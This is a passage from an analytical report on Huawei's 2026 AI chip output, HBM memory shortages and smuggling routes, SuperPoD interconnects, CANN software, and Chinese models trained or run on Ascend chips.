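XMC, a smaller company, has been building an HBM line with a capacity of 3,000 wafers a month since early 2024, but there is no confirmation that it has started production. Export controls slow these efforts by restricting some of the newest stacking tools. But according to Patel and colleagues, CXMT can run older tools more slowly at little extra cost and can still buy the equipment for vertical connections from Japan.

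### Smuggled memory

US rules ban exports of HBM on its own, but whether a packaged chip can be exported depends on its processor. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) describes a way to exploit this, first reported by The Information. A smuggler designs processors too weak to be useful in data centres, and packaging firms in Taiwan, South Korea and South-east Asia attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to them. The packages travel to Hong Kong under the processor's export code, and couriers carry them into mainland China in luggage and car boots. Workshops then melt the solder, remove the memory and throw the processors away, though many memory stacks crack or warp in the process.

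According to the same report, Huawei has asked some customers to find their own HBM, and has told some that the 960DT will mostly use Samsung and SK Hynix memory. Both Korean companies say they comply with export rules. The report relies heavily on anonymous dealers and gives no shipment volumes. Still, Huawei probably wouldn't ask its customers to find memory if CXMT could supply enough.

The United States tightened its chip rules in November 2026, but the new limits on data centres that serve Chinese clients don't cover HBM. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also makes it harder for foundries and packaging firms to clear unapproved designers' advanced chips for export. That change could catch some decoys, but a deliberately weak processor made on an old process might not count as an advanced chip.

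The weakest input to Epoch AI's estimate is its figure for smuggled memory, which it gets by converting unusual revenue at the distributors CoAsia and Faraday into memory at $15 per gigabyte. A Shenzhen broker quoted by Stan said an HBM3E unit now costs about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. For a stack of 24 or 36 GB, that is $110 to $170 per gigabyte. If the distributors charged anything close to this in 2026, the same revenue would represent about a tenth as much memory. On the other hand, the method misses smugglers who don't use these distributors. Patel and colleagues thought the CoAsia and Faraday route had already closed by September 2025.

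The shortage has made Huawei's chips more expensive. Reuters' *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the 950DT's price rose by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000. At the new price, if Nvidia's B300 still costs $40,000, it would offer more than six times as much FP4 speed per dollar as the 950DT and nearly twice as much memory bandwidth per dollar. That removes most of the 950DT's apparent cost advantage. The 950PR's price rose from about 60,000 to more than 80,000 yuan during the year, and the 910C's from about 90,000 to more than 110,000.

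### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI matches each source of memory with the chip that can use it and adds up the results.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 0.51 | 121,000 |
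| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 0.59 | 880,000 |

Each 910C counts as more H100-equivalents than the newer 950 because Epoch AI rates the 910C by its FP16 speed. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips come to about 23 million H100-equivalents, or 3.9 each. Huawei's 0.88 million H100-equivalents are 3.8% of Nvidia's total, or at most 6% within Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

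About a third of the chips in the table use foreign memory, but those chips provide 43% of the total computing power. Once the stockpile is gone, Huawei will have to replace the 910Cs just to keep its output steady. Matching their computing power on paper would take about 670,000 Ascend 950s.

The largest entry, for the 950PR, rests on a production target that Tom's Hardware reported in May and on Epoch AI's inference that the chip's memory isn't HBM. That inference is more convincing than the alternative because the chip's bandwidth is low for HBM and, in a purported photograph, its memory modules appear to sit too far from the computing dies. However, Huawei calls the memory a type of HBM, without saying who makes it, and Tom's Hardware also describes a card based on the chip as carrying HBM. If Epoch AI is wrong, all of Huawei's output depends on this scarce memory, rather than half of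 it.

### What Huawei has shipped

The best count so far supports a total of roughly 1.5 million chips in 2026. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of the year, according to the market research firm IDC (Baptista and Pan, *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*). To reach 1.5 million, it would need to ship another 928,000 in the second half. Huawei managed a similarly steep increase in 2025, when it shipped a little over 300,000 in the first half and about 812,000 in the full year.

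Huawei's revenue forecast points to a somewhat lower number. Tom's Hardware reported in May that the company expected AI chip revenue of about $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Dividing the 2025 revenue by IDC's unit count for that year gives about $9,200 per chip. At that average, $12 billion would correspond to 1.3 million chips. This is only a rough check, because prices and the mix of models have since changed and Huawei based the forecast on orders it had already received.

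Forecasts by Patel and colleagues have a mixed record. In September 2025 they expected Huawei to ship 805,000 chips that year, almost exactly what IDC later counted. They also predicted that Huawei would make fewer chips in 2026 than in 2025 if it could not smuggle memory, and that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks of HBM in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Huawei shipped about twice that many chips in the first six months of 2026.

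Patel and colleagues' basic argument that memory had replaced dies as the bottleneck has held up well. Epoch AI's estimate of Chinese HBM is even lower than theirs. But Huawei still had some of its stockpile, it probably got more smuggled memory, and it designed the 950PR to do without HBM. Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for the leading models, but Huawei used it for prefill, which needs less bandwidth.

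Evidence on individual chips is thinner:

- Huawei said in September that customers had deployed more than 1,000 systems built from 910Cs, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). At 384 chips each, these would contain about 384,000, or over a third of the roughly 1 million 910Cs in Epoch AI's calculations.
- DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT*. That is half of all the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.
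- Some recent buyers of the 950DT will have to wait until the second half of 2027, as reported in 聯合新聞網's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年*. Huawei began deploying the chip at scale in August but expects to supply large systems built from it in volume only at the end of 2026 or in early 2027.

The long waits and CXMT's slow start suggest that Epoch AI's estimate of 320,000 950DTs in 2026 is somewhat high. A shortfall would reduce the computing power of Huawei's output by at most 160,000 H100-equivalents, and that output would still be about 3% of Nvidia's.

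### Other Chinese designers

Huawei accounts for about half of the AI chips that Chinese companies ship. The 2025 figures below come from IDC data in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*, and the 2026 figures come from IDC's market shares in Baptista and Pan.

| Designer | Units in 2025 | Share of Chinese designers' shipments in 2025 | Units in first half of 2026 |
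|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 812,000 | 49% | 572,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | 16% | About 140,000 |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 7% | About 100,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | 7% | About 80,000 |
| Hygon | About 83,000 | 5% | About 60,000 |

Chinese companies shipped 1.65 million chips in 2025 and had 41% of their home market. The data reported for 2026 put Huawei's share of the Chinese designers' total between about 43% and 60%, but don't include the total itself. Cambricon's chip volume in six months nearly matched its volume for all of 2025. Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller company, doubled its planned shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 chips this year, according to one of Reuters' sources, and diverted chips meant for its own use.

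Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips in China in the first half, still more than Huawei. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, has since said Ascend outsells Nvidia there. His claim may be true of later months or a narrower group of products, but it does not match IDC's first-half figures.

These totals also depend on what counts as an AI chip. In April, DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecast that Chinese companies would ship 2.123 million "high-end" cloud accelerators in 2026, 136% more than in 2025. It expected Huawei to supply more than half of these, and Chinese companies together to have about 13% of the world market. The forecast implies that Chinese companies shipped only about 900,000 in 2025, so DIGITIMES must exclude many chips that IDC includes.

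An estimate for Huawei alone leaves out much of China's production. But the other designers also need HBM, so some of their growth may use HBM that Huawei would otherwise have used. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028.

### Output without imported memory

Epoch AI also models what Huawei could make with only Chinese HBM. It starts with SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers CXMT will devote to HBM each month: 5,000 at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It adds a tenth as many from XMC, adjusts for yields and Huawei's share, and allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip. It assumes Nvidia gets 52% of the world's HBM in 2026 and 44% in both 2027 and 2028.

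On this basis, Huawei's output would rise from about 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 to about 1 million in 2028. Nvidia's would rise to nearly 100 million, so Huawei's would still be only about 1% of that. Chinese HBM production grows fast in this model, but the chips that use it fall further behind.

| How many times Nvidia exceeds Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 | 11 |
| Computing power per GB of HBM | 2.7 | 9 |
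| Total computing power | About 200 | About 100 |
| Memory bandwidth per GB of HBM | 0.96 | 2.9 |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 | 32 |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the total gap in computing power. By 2028, memory supply and chip performance would contribute about equally to that gap. Huawei could get more computing power out of each gigabyte of memory by pairing it with more silicon, but SMIC's capacity might then become the bottleneck.

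The gap is smaller in memory bandwidth, where Ascend chips compare better with Nvidia's. On that measure, Huawei's output would be 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028.

Epoch AI tests two cases that are more favourable to Huawei. In one, Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supply, and its output rises to about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's. The smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion even at $15 per gigabyte, and around $300 billion or more at the Shenzhen broker's price.

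The other case is for 2030. It assumes that China can process 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of that year (some other estimates are 1.4 million) and that 30% of them go to HBM. This would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would make only the Ascend 980 and produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, or 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Nvidia will presumably make more by 2030, so Huawei's output would be a smaller percentage of Nvidia's that year.

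Epoch AI had to guess the 980's specifications and assumed 384 GB of memory and 16 PFLOPS in FP4. Huawei's preliminary figures from September give the same memory and a much higher FP4 speed, 28 PFLOPS, but an FP8 speed slightly below what Epoch AI's assumption implies. The H100 comparison depends on FP8 speed, so the new roadmap barely changes the result.

### Could these models be too low?

Outside estimates have been too low before. Patel and colleagues rightly rejected a figure of 200,000 Ascend chips that circulated in 2025, as IDC later counted four times as many. Their own forecast for 2026 was also too low, because Huawei found ways to use less HBM.

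The 1% figure has a similar weakness, because it excludes chips that use other kinds of memory, even though the 950PR's memory is probably Chinese too. Adding the 750,000 950PRs to the 2026 case would raise Huawei's output to about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.2% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI saw no sign in the roadmap that Huawei would make more such chips. But the revised roadmap includes a 960PR with only a quarter of the 960DT's bandwidth, which suggests that Huawei plans to use cheaper memory again.

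CXMT could also expand faster than expected. Patel and colleagues called their forecast somewhat conservative and warned that better yields or more stockpiled equipment could raise output. CXMT's yields are only 20% to 30%, so improving them could double its HBM output without using more wafers. It could also raise the share of its DRAM capacity that goes to HBM, which Epoch AI assumes will be only about 9% in 2026. Epoch AI also treats the wafer figures as year-end rates and adds the five-month delay, timing assumptions that together cut its 2026 estimate for chips with Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

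These objections could change the estimate of Huawei's output by a factor of two or even four, but Nvidia's lead is much larger. If Huawei had made four times as many 950DTs with Chinese HBM in 2026, its total would have risen to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, or 5% of Nvidia's. There is also little evidence from late 2026 that CXMT is ahead of schedule. The forecasts for 2028 and beyond are more likely to be badly wrong, because they depend on factories that CXMT is still building and yields it has yet to reach.

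## How Huawei links its chips and what its software can do

Huawei makes up for slow chips by connecting far more of them than Nvidia does. At the company's 2025 conference, rotating chairman Xu said that Huawei lacks access to advanced manufacturing processes and so decided to concentrate on combining chips (Xu, 2025, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*). In 2019, Huawei began work on UnifiedBus, a set of rules that lets chips exchange data and use one another's memory directly. Huawei calls a system built this way a SuperPoD.

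Large models don't fit on one chip, so the chips that share a model have to keep exchanging intermediate results. A chip does no useful work while it waits for data, so extra chips help only if the network between them is fast enough.

### Inside the CloudMatrix 384

The CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs and 192 ordinary processors across 16 racks. Huawei sells the hardware as the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD and uses the name CloudMatrix for its cloud version. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes its network. Each of the 48 servers contains eight Ascends and seven small switches, and four of the racks hold the 112 larger switches. Data going to another server passes through a small switch, a larger one, and then a small switch in the destination server. Every larger switch has 48 ports, one for each server, so data never crosses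 more than three switches.

The network is non-blocking, meaning that the links leading out of a server can carry as much data as its chips can send. All the chips can therefore transmit at full speed at once, at 400 gigabytes per second each. Zuo and colleagues report that bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than within a server, and that the extra delay is under a microsecond. As a result, a programmer can treat the 384 chips as nearly interchangeable.

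### The hierarchy of the Atlas 950

The Atlas 950 SuperPoD links up to 8,192 Ascend 950DTs. At full size it fills 160 cabinets and takes up 1,000 square metres. Epoch AI argues that Huawei cannot build a non-blocking network for so many chips and has to use a hierarchy, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod of 1,024 and eight pods in the whole system. The design comes from a Huawei paper, *UB-Mesh* (2025). It favours direct links between nearby chips, with small switches within each pod and larger ones between pods. Data moves quickly between neighbouring chips, but has to pass through several shared links to reach a distant one.

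Huawei advertises a total bandwidth of 16 petabytes per second, which is 8,192 chips multiplied by 2 terabytes per second each, counting both directions. This figure measures how fast the chips can put data into the network and take it out (injection bandwidth). It does not measure how much data the network can carry from one end to the other.

Suppose all 64 chips in a rack try to send data to another pod at 1 terabyte per second each, but the rack's outgoing links can carry only 16 terabytes per second in total. Each chip would get a quarter of a terabyte per second, even though its own connection is no slower. The figure of 16 is invented because Huawei doesn't publish the real one. It also doesn't publish the bandwidth between pairs of distant chips or between two halves of the system, according to Epoch AI.

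Huawei (2025) says the system connects 8,192 chips "without convergence", which in networking usually means that no layer has less capacity than the one below it. That would contradict Epoch AI's account, and only measurements could show which is right. Even if Huawei is right, a chip with direct links to many neighbours must divide its bandwidth among them, so no pair gets the full terabyte over its direct link.

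### How Nvidia's racks compare

| System | Chips | Bandwidth per chip, each way (TB/s) | Peak speed of the system (PFLOPS) | Non-blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 | 300 (FP16) | Yes |
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 1.0 | 8,000 (FP8) | Disputed |
| Nvidia NVL72, Blackwell | 72 | 0.9 | About 360 (FP8) | Yes |
| Nvidia NVL72, Rubin | 72 | 1.8 | About 1,260 (FP8) | Yes |

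Nvidia puts 72 chips in one rack and connects them with copper. Xu compared the Atlas 950 with the Rubin version of that rack and claimed that Huawei's system has 56.8 times as many chips and 6.7 times as much computing power. At that ratio, seven Nvidia racks would provide more FP8 arithmetic than Huawei's 160 cabinets. Xu's chip ratio counts each of Nvidia's dies separately. Counting packages instead gives Huawei 114 times as many chips.

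Those seven racks would not form one fast system, however, because the bandwidth available to each chip falls from 900 to 100 gigabytes per second when data leaves a Blackwell rack. Nvidia accepts this drop and relies on software to keep the heaviest traffic inside the rack, where 72 chips are fast enough to do a great deal together. It also plans larger systems, including one with 576 chips in 2028.

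Huawei's links look even better relative to the speed of its chips. The 950DT has 1 terabyte per second of link bandwidth for each PFLOPS of FP8 arithmetic, compared with about 0.18 for the B300 and 0.1 for Rubin. A slower chip produces results more slowly, so its network has less data to carry each second.

The drawback of this approach is high power use. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a CloudMatrix 384 draws about 560 kilowatts and a Blackwell NVL72 about 145. Huawei's system is roughly 1.7 times as fast in FP16, so it needs about 2.3 times as much power for the same arithmetic. The chips account for much of the difference, but the links add to it. According to Xu, copper can connect at most two cabinets. Larger systems need optical modules, which use power and can fail. Xu says Huawei has made its optical links 100 times more reliable and extended their range to over 200 metres.

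### Which models suit a large system

A mixture-of-experts model can make good use of many linked chips. DeepSeek-R1, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. When the experts sit on different chips, the system sends the token's data to those eight, then collects and combines their results before moving on to the next layer.

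Spreading the experts over more chips speeds up decode because each chip stores fewer of them and reads less from memory at every step. On the CloudMatrix 384, Zuo and colleagues spread each layer over 320 dies, with one expert on each. Some dies hold the shared expert, which every token uses, or a duplicate of another expert. DeepSeek's own service used groups of 144 Nvidia H800s, with three experts on each GPU.

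Each such layer requires two rounds of messages. According to Epoch AI, most of these messages are tiny, so the number a chip can handle per second matters more than the bandwidth of its links. That suits Huawei, but on an Atlas 950, software would still have to keep most of the traffic between nearby chips.

Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic of a single layer across chips, which then have to exchange partial results constantly, so it works best within a rack. Pipeline parallelism, which gives each group of chips different layers, and data parallelism, which gives each group different training examples, produce less traffic and can span pods more easily. A lab training on the Atlas 950 therefore has to arrange its model to suit the network, but the arrangement matters much less on the CloudMatrix 384.

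### What Huawei has measured

The best published results come from Zuo and colleagues at Huawei and SiliconFlow, a Chinese company. They ran DeepSeek-R1 on a CloudMatrix 384, using prompts of about 4,000 tokens, and compared their results with figures others had published. These included DeepSeek's figures for its own service on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links.

| Measure | Ascend 910C | H800 (DeepSeek) |
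|---|---|---|
| Prefill, tokens per second per chip | 6,688 | 4,026 |
| Decode, tokens per second per chip | 1,943 | 1,850 |
| Peak 8-bit speed (TFLOPS) | About 1,500 | 1,979 |
| Prefill tokens per second per TFLOPS | 4.45 | 2.03 |
| Decode tokens per second per TFLOPS | 1.29 | 0.93 |

The Ascend was ahead on every measure of output, despite a lower peak speed. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so the Ascend's prefill result works out to roughly 33% of its theoretical speed, and the H800's to about 15%.

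These comparisons favour Huawei in two ways. DeepSeek's figures describe a working service with fluctuating demand, while Huawei ran a controlled test. The H800s were also in servers of eight, and the links between servers ran at 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second, so no fast network connected more than eight chips. A Blackwell rack would have been a much tougher comparison. The results still show that Huawei's chips can serve a leading model efficiently when specialists tune the software.

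The decode figure was measured with a limit of 50 milliseconds per token. Lowering the limit to 15 milliseconds gave each user faster responses, but each chip had to serve fewer users at once and its total output fell to 538 tokens per second.

Xu projected that Huawei's Atlas 950 would train models 17 times as fast as the 384-chip system, although its peak speed is about 27 times as high. By Huawei's own figures, the share of peak speed that the Atlas 950 uses in training will be only about five-eighths of the 384-chip system's share. Part of the difference may be due to work that has to stay in FP16, where the new chip has less of an advantage.

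### Deployment and the Atlas 960E

By September 2025, Huawei had deployed more than 300 of its 384-chip systems to over 20 customers. A year later, it had deployed more than 1,000. Huawei's *Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation* (2026) adds that the Atlas 950 is in "large-scale commercial use". It doesn't give the size of these systems, which customers can build up in steps of 64 chips. The 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would fill only 39 systems of the maximum size. Huawei's planned Atlas 950 SuperCluster, which combines 64 maximum-size systems, would need 524,288 chips, more than the year's estimated production.

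The Atlas 960E, announced in September 2026, links up to 4,096 Ascend 960s, half as many chips as the Atlas 950. It reaches the same 8 EFLOPS in FP8 (an EFLOPS is 1,000 PFLOPS) because each chip is twice as fast. ServerNews' *Huawei представила ИИ-систему Atlas 960E SuperPoD на базе UnifiedBus и NPO* gives its FP4 speed as 16 EFLOPS and its network's round-trip delay as about 2 microseconds. In 2025 Xu had described an Atlas 960 with 15,488 chips.

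The main change is in the optics. Conventional optical modules plug into the edge of a machine, 15 to 30 centimetres from the switch chip. An 800-gigabit module uses 14 to 17 watts, nearly half of it to clean up a signal that has travelled that distance through copper, according to Tom's Hardware's *Near-packaged optics (NPO) gains ground* (2026). Near-packaged optics sit beside the chip and can work without the clean-up circuit. They also fit into sockets, so a technician can replace a faulty one.

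Huawei says 5,500 of its new optical units replace 48,000 conventional modules and save more than 550 kilowatts. The conventional modules would draw roughly 670 to 820 kilowatts, so the claim is plausible. The saving is at least 134 watts per Ascend chip. Huawei also says the design doubles the time between faults and keeps the system available 99.8% of the time, which would mean about 17 hours of downtime a year.

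Huawei simulated training on a cluster of 100,000 chips. Model FLOPs utilization was 2.75 times as high when the cluster was built from SuperPoDs of about 4,000 chips as when it was built from eight-chip servers. Huawei attributes the servers' lower utilization to communication, which it says takes over 40% of training time. But removing 40% of the time would make a run only 1.67 times as fast. For a gain of 2.75, the server cluster would have to lose at least 64% of its time to delays that the SuperPoDs avoid. Huawei must therefore have assumed a loss much greater than 40% or included other improvements in the simulation. It also didn't compare SuperPoDs with Nvidia's 72-chip racks, which is the comparison that matters most to a lab that can choose between them.

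### What CANN does

CANN turns a model written in a framework such as PyTorch into instructions for Ascend chips. Its driver controls the hardware, its runtime allocates memory and schedules work, and its libraries contain ready-made routines for common operations and for communication between chips. Its graph engine analyzes the whole calculation and combines steps where it can, so the chip doesn't have to write every intermediate result to memory and read it back.

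Ordinary PyTorch code can move to Ascend with few changes because Huawei supplies an adapter. Kernels, the small programs that carry out particular operations on the chip, are harder to move. Labs write their own kernels for the parts of a model where speed matters most. A CUDA kernel uses Nvidia's instructions and libraries, and its author has usually tuned it to the memory and arithmetic units of a particular Nvidia chip. Each die of the 910C has 24 cores for multiplying matrices and 48 separate cores for simpler operations on lists of numbers. A programmer has to divide the work between them, so moving a kernel often means redesigning it.

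The Ascend 950 narrows this difference. Earlier Ascend chips applied one instruction to a whole block of numbers, an approach called SIMD, which works well when the data is neatly arranged. CUDA uses SIMT, in which many threads run the same program but each can fetch its own data from a different place. The 950 supports both. It also reads memory in pieces of 128 bytes instead of 512, so a program that needs 128 bytes from each of many scattered locations no longer fetches four times as much data as it uses.

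Programmers can therefore keep more of a CUDA kernel's structure when they rewrite it for the 950, but they still have to translate it into Huawei's tools and tune it again. The 910C lacks the new mode, so a lab that uses both chips may need two versions of its most important kernels.

### What opening the source has brought

In 2025 Huawei promised to publish most of CANN's source code by the end of the year. For the compiler and the virtual instruction set, it promised only open interfaces, which would let outsiders connect their own tools to these parts but not necessarily change them. By February 2026, Huawei (2026) was describing CANN as fully open source and listing support for Triton and TileLang, languages for writing kernels that can run on more than one make of chip. This support could matter more than the published code, because a lab that writes its kernels in Triton depends less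 on CUDA.

CANN's open-source community has more than 5,200 active users a month, and outside developers outnumber Huawei's own, a Huawei executive said in Sina Finance's *华为称昇腾有能力有机会构建AI新生态* (2026). The executive also said the project adds over 30,000 lines of code a day, which measures activity but is weak evidence of quality. ITPro's *Huawei reiterates its commitment to open source standards at Connect 2026* (2026) mentions 7,200 partners in a passage about CANN, but Huawei's own release gives that figure for Kunpeng, its line of ordinary processors.

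### Will the labs' use improve the software?

Epoch AI thinks CANN could catch up with CUDA. Much of CUDA's strength comes from leading AI companies that push Nvidia's chips to their limits and run into problems, which Nvidia then fixes in its software or in the next chip. Chinese labs could do the same for Huawei. They are short of computing power, so they have good reason to get more out of each chip, and export controls push more of their work onto Ascend. Many also publish their models, so they have less to lose by telling Huawei how their next model will work.

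This seems to have begun. Xu said that DeepSeek's success in early 2025 prompted customers to send Huawei many complaints and suggestions, and that discussing them led the company to open CANN. Huawei's engineers also spent the first four months of that year improving how the 910B and 910C ran models for users.

Epoch AI judges that CANN, Huawei's software for programming its chips, remains years behind Nvidia's CUDA, and Chinese labs still choose Nvidia when they can get it. Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train a model on Ascend chips, but they could not complete the run. The good results on the CloudMatrix 384 took a great deal of specialised work. The paper reporting that work has 46 authors, and the team wrote new routines for that machine. A lab without such help would probably get worse results. The choice of inference software can change performance more than tenfold on identical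 hardware, so weaknesses in CANN could reduce a lab's performance more than the difference in chip specifications does.

The larger SuperPoDs will also demand more of CANN, because it will have to assign each piece of work to a place in the hierarchy. Nvidia continues to learn from its customers, who use many more chips than Huawei's do, so CANN could trail CUDA for years even if it improves quickly.

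## Which models have been trained or run on Huawei chips

Several leading Chinese models run commercially on Huawei chips, but none of the six frontier labs has documented training one from scratch on them. The best-documented cases of full training come from Huawei and China Telecom, a state-owned phone operator. News reports often describe a model as "built on" Huawei's Ascend chips, which can mean anything from running it for users to training it from scratch.

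### Four steps of difficulty

Claims about models on Huawei chips fall into four groups, from easiest to hardest:

1. Running a finished model. The chips only calculate answers. An operator can divide users among small groups of chips, and if one group fails, the others carry on.
2. Further training of an existing model. The chips also adjust the parameters, but they start from a model that already works and usually process little data, so a failed run costs little.
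3. Pretraining a small model from scratch. Thousands of chips work in lockstep on trillions of tokens.
4. Pretraining a frontier model from scratch. This can take more than ten times as much arithmetic as the third step, on a bigger cluster or over a longer period.

Training also needs far more memory than inference. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which would fit on seven Ascend 910Cs in FP4. A standard training method also keeps a more precise copy of each parameter and two running averages that guide its updates. At 32 bits each, these three values would take up 19.2 terabytes across the model, filling 150 of the chips before the lab stored anything else.

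| Model | Who trained or adapted it | Date | Step on Huawei chips | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE | Huawei | May 2025 | 4, by the standards of early 2025 | Huawei's technical report |
| R2 | DeepSeek | 2025 | 4, attempted without success | Anonymous sources |
| TeleChat3 | China Telecom | January 2026 | 3 | Company statements |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | February 2026 | 1 | Technical report and model card |
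| V4-Flash | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 1, plus an unspecified part of training | Huawei's statement |
| V4-Pro | Shenzhen Loop Area Institute | July 2026 | 2 | Technical report |
| Xing4.1-Preview | China Telecom | Late 2026 | Between 3 and 4 | Technical report |
| V5 | DeepSeek | 2027 | 4, planned | Anonymous sources |

### Huawei's Pangu models

Huawei was the first to publish detailed results. *Pangu Ultra* (2025), released in April, describes a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. A month later, *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) described a mixture-of-experts model that Huawei trained on about 6,000 Ascend chips. Training reached a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 30.0%, and Huawei judged the model comparable to DeepSeek-R1, which had come out in January.

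The team simulated how different model designs would run on the hardware and used the results to choose the model's dimensions, which avoided expensive test runs. It then cut the traffic between experts and the memory needed for intermediate results.

An MFU of 30% is respectable, but a higher MFU is easier to reach on a slower chip and does not mean faster training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an MFU of 21% for pretraining on Nvidia's B300. The B300 peaks at 2,250 TFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, so 21% is about 470 TFLOPS of useful work. A 910C peaks at about 780 TFLOPS, so 30% is only about 235. The comparison is rough because the two models differ.

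*Pangu Ultra MoE* is good evidence that Ascend chips can complete a large training run. It is weaker evidence about what other companies can do with them, because Huawei's researchers could get help from the people who designed the chips and wrote the software.

### DeepSeek's failed attempt in 2025

The Financial Times reported in August 2025, citing people familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek had tried to train R2, the planned successor to R1, on Ascend chips after officials encouraged it to use them. Persistent technical problems prevented a successful run, even with help from Huawei's engineers. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference.

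The story relies on anonymous sources, and without the number of chips or the types of error, outsiders cannot tell whether the hardware, the links between chips or the software caused most of the problems. But it fits the other evidence. DeepSeek designs unusual models and writes its own low-level code for Nvidia chips, so it had more to rebuild than a company using standard methods. Huawei's success with Pangu in the same months did not carry over to DeepSeek, its most important outside customer.

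### A smaller model from China Telecom

In January 2026 China Telecom released TeleChat3, which has 105 billion parameters and uses 4.7 billion of them for each token. The company trained it on 15 trillion tokens using Huawei's older Ascend 910B chips and MindSpore, Huawei's alternative to PyTorch, according to RCR Wireless' *China Telecom built its own AI models with home-grown hardware* (2026). The article calls the TeleChat3 series China's first large mixture-of-experts models trained entirely on domestic chips, but Pangu Ultra MoE, which was also trained on them, came eight months earlier.

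Pretraining TeleChat3 took about 4.2 × 10²³ operations, estimated at six operations per active parameter per token. This was a real pretraining run by a company other than Huawei, but GLM-5 took about 16 times as many operations. China Telecom did not disclose how efficiently the chips ran or how often they failed.

### Did Z.ai train GLM-5 on Huawei chips?

Z.ai launched GLM-5 on 11 February 2026. The model has 744 billion parameters and performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in Z.ai's tests. Many outlets have reported that Z.ai trained it entirely on Huawei chips. If so, Z.ai would be the first frontier lab to reach the fourth step, but its own documents describe only the first step.

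The mistaken belief that GLM-5 was trained on Huawei chips may have begun with the launch statement. *La startup china Zhipu lanza un nuevo modelo de IA* (Mo, Goh and Chen), the Spanish version of a Reuters story, cites the statement as saying that Z.ai developed the model using domestic chips "for inference". It lists Huawei's Ascend alongside chips from Moore Threads, Cambricon and Kunlunxin. Without "for inference", the sentence seems to be about training. The *GLM-5* model card, published with the downloadable parameters, mentions Ascend only in its deployment instructions.

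The technical report *GLM-5* (2026) describes how Z.ai adapted the model to seven makes of Chinese chip, with Huawei's Ascend as the worked example. To fit the model on a single Ascend server, Z.ai compressed the experts, which hold most of the parameters, to 4-bit numbers and the other main parts to 8-bit numbers. It also merged 13 small operations into one and adapted two inference engines, the programs that schedule users' requests. These changes help to run a finished model. The section on pretraining infrastructure explains how Z.ai saved memory and scheduled work, but does not name any chip.

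Two details suggest that Z.ai used Nvidia chips for at least part of its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores:

- Z.ai generated the model's practice answers in FP8 to save time. The 910C has no native FP8 arithmetic, and for deployment on Ascend Z.ai used integer formats instead.
- Z.ai describes what happened when it trained with a version of one routine written for Nvidia's CUDA.

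Neither detail is conclusive. Storing numbers in FP8 saves memory bandwidth even on a chip that has to convert them before calculating, and Z.ai may have run the CUDA routine only in a test. They also aren't evidence about pretraining, which could have taken place on other machines.

Z.ai's silence is hard to interpret. The company is under US sanctions, so it has reason not to advertise any Nvidia chips it has. But the Chinese government wants to show progress towards self-sufficiency, and training a frontier model wholly on Chinese chips would have been a major achievement. Z.ai announced that it had adapted the model to seven domestic platforms. It would be odd to publicise that but not the training, so the claim is probably wrong.

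### Was there enough computing power?

Arithmetic alone cannot rule it out. GLM-5 uses 40 billion parameters per token, and Z.ai trained its base model on 28.5 trillion tokens:

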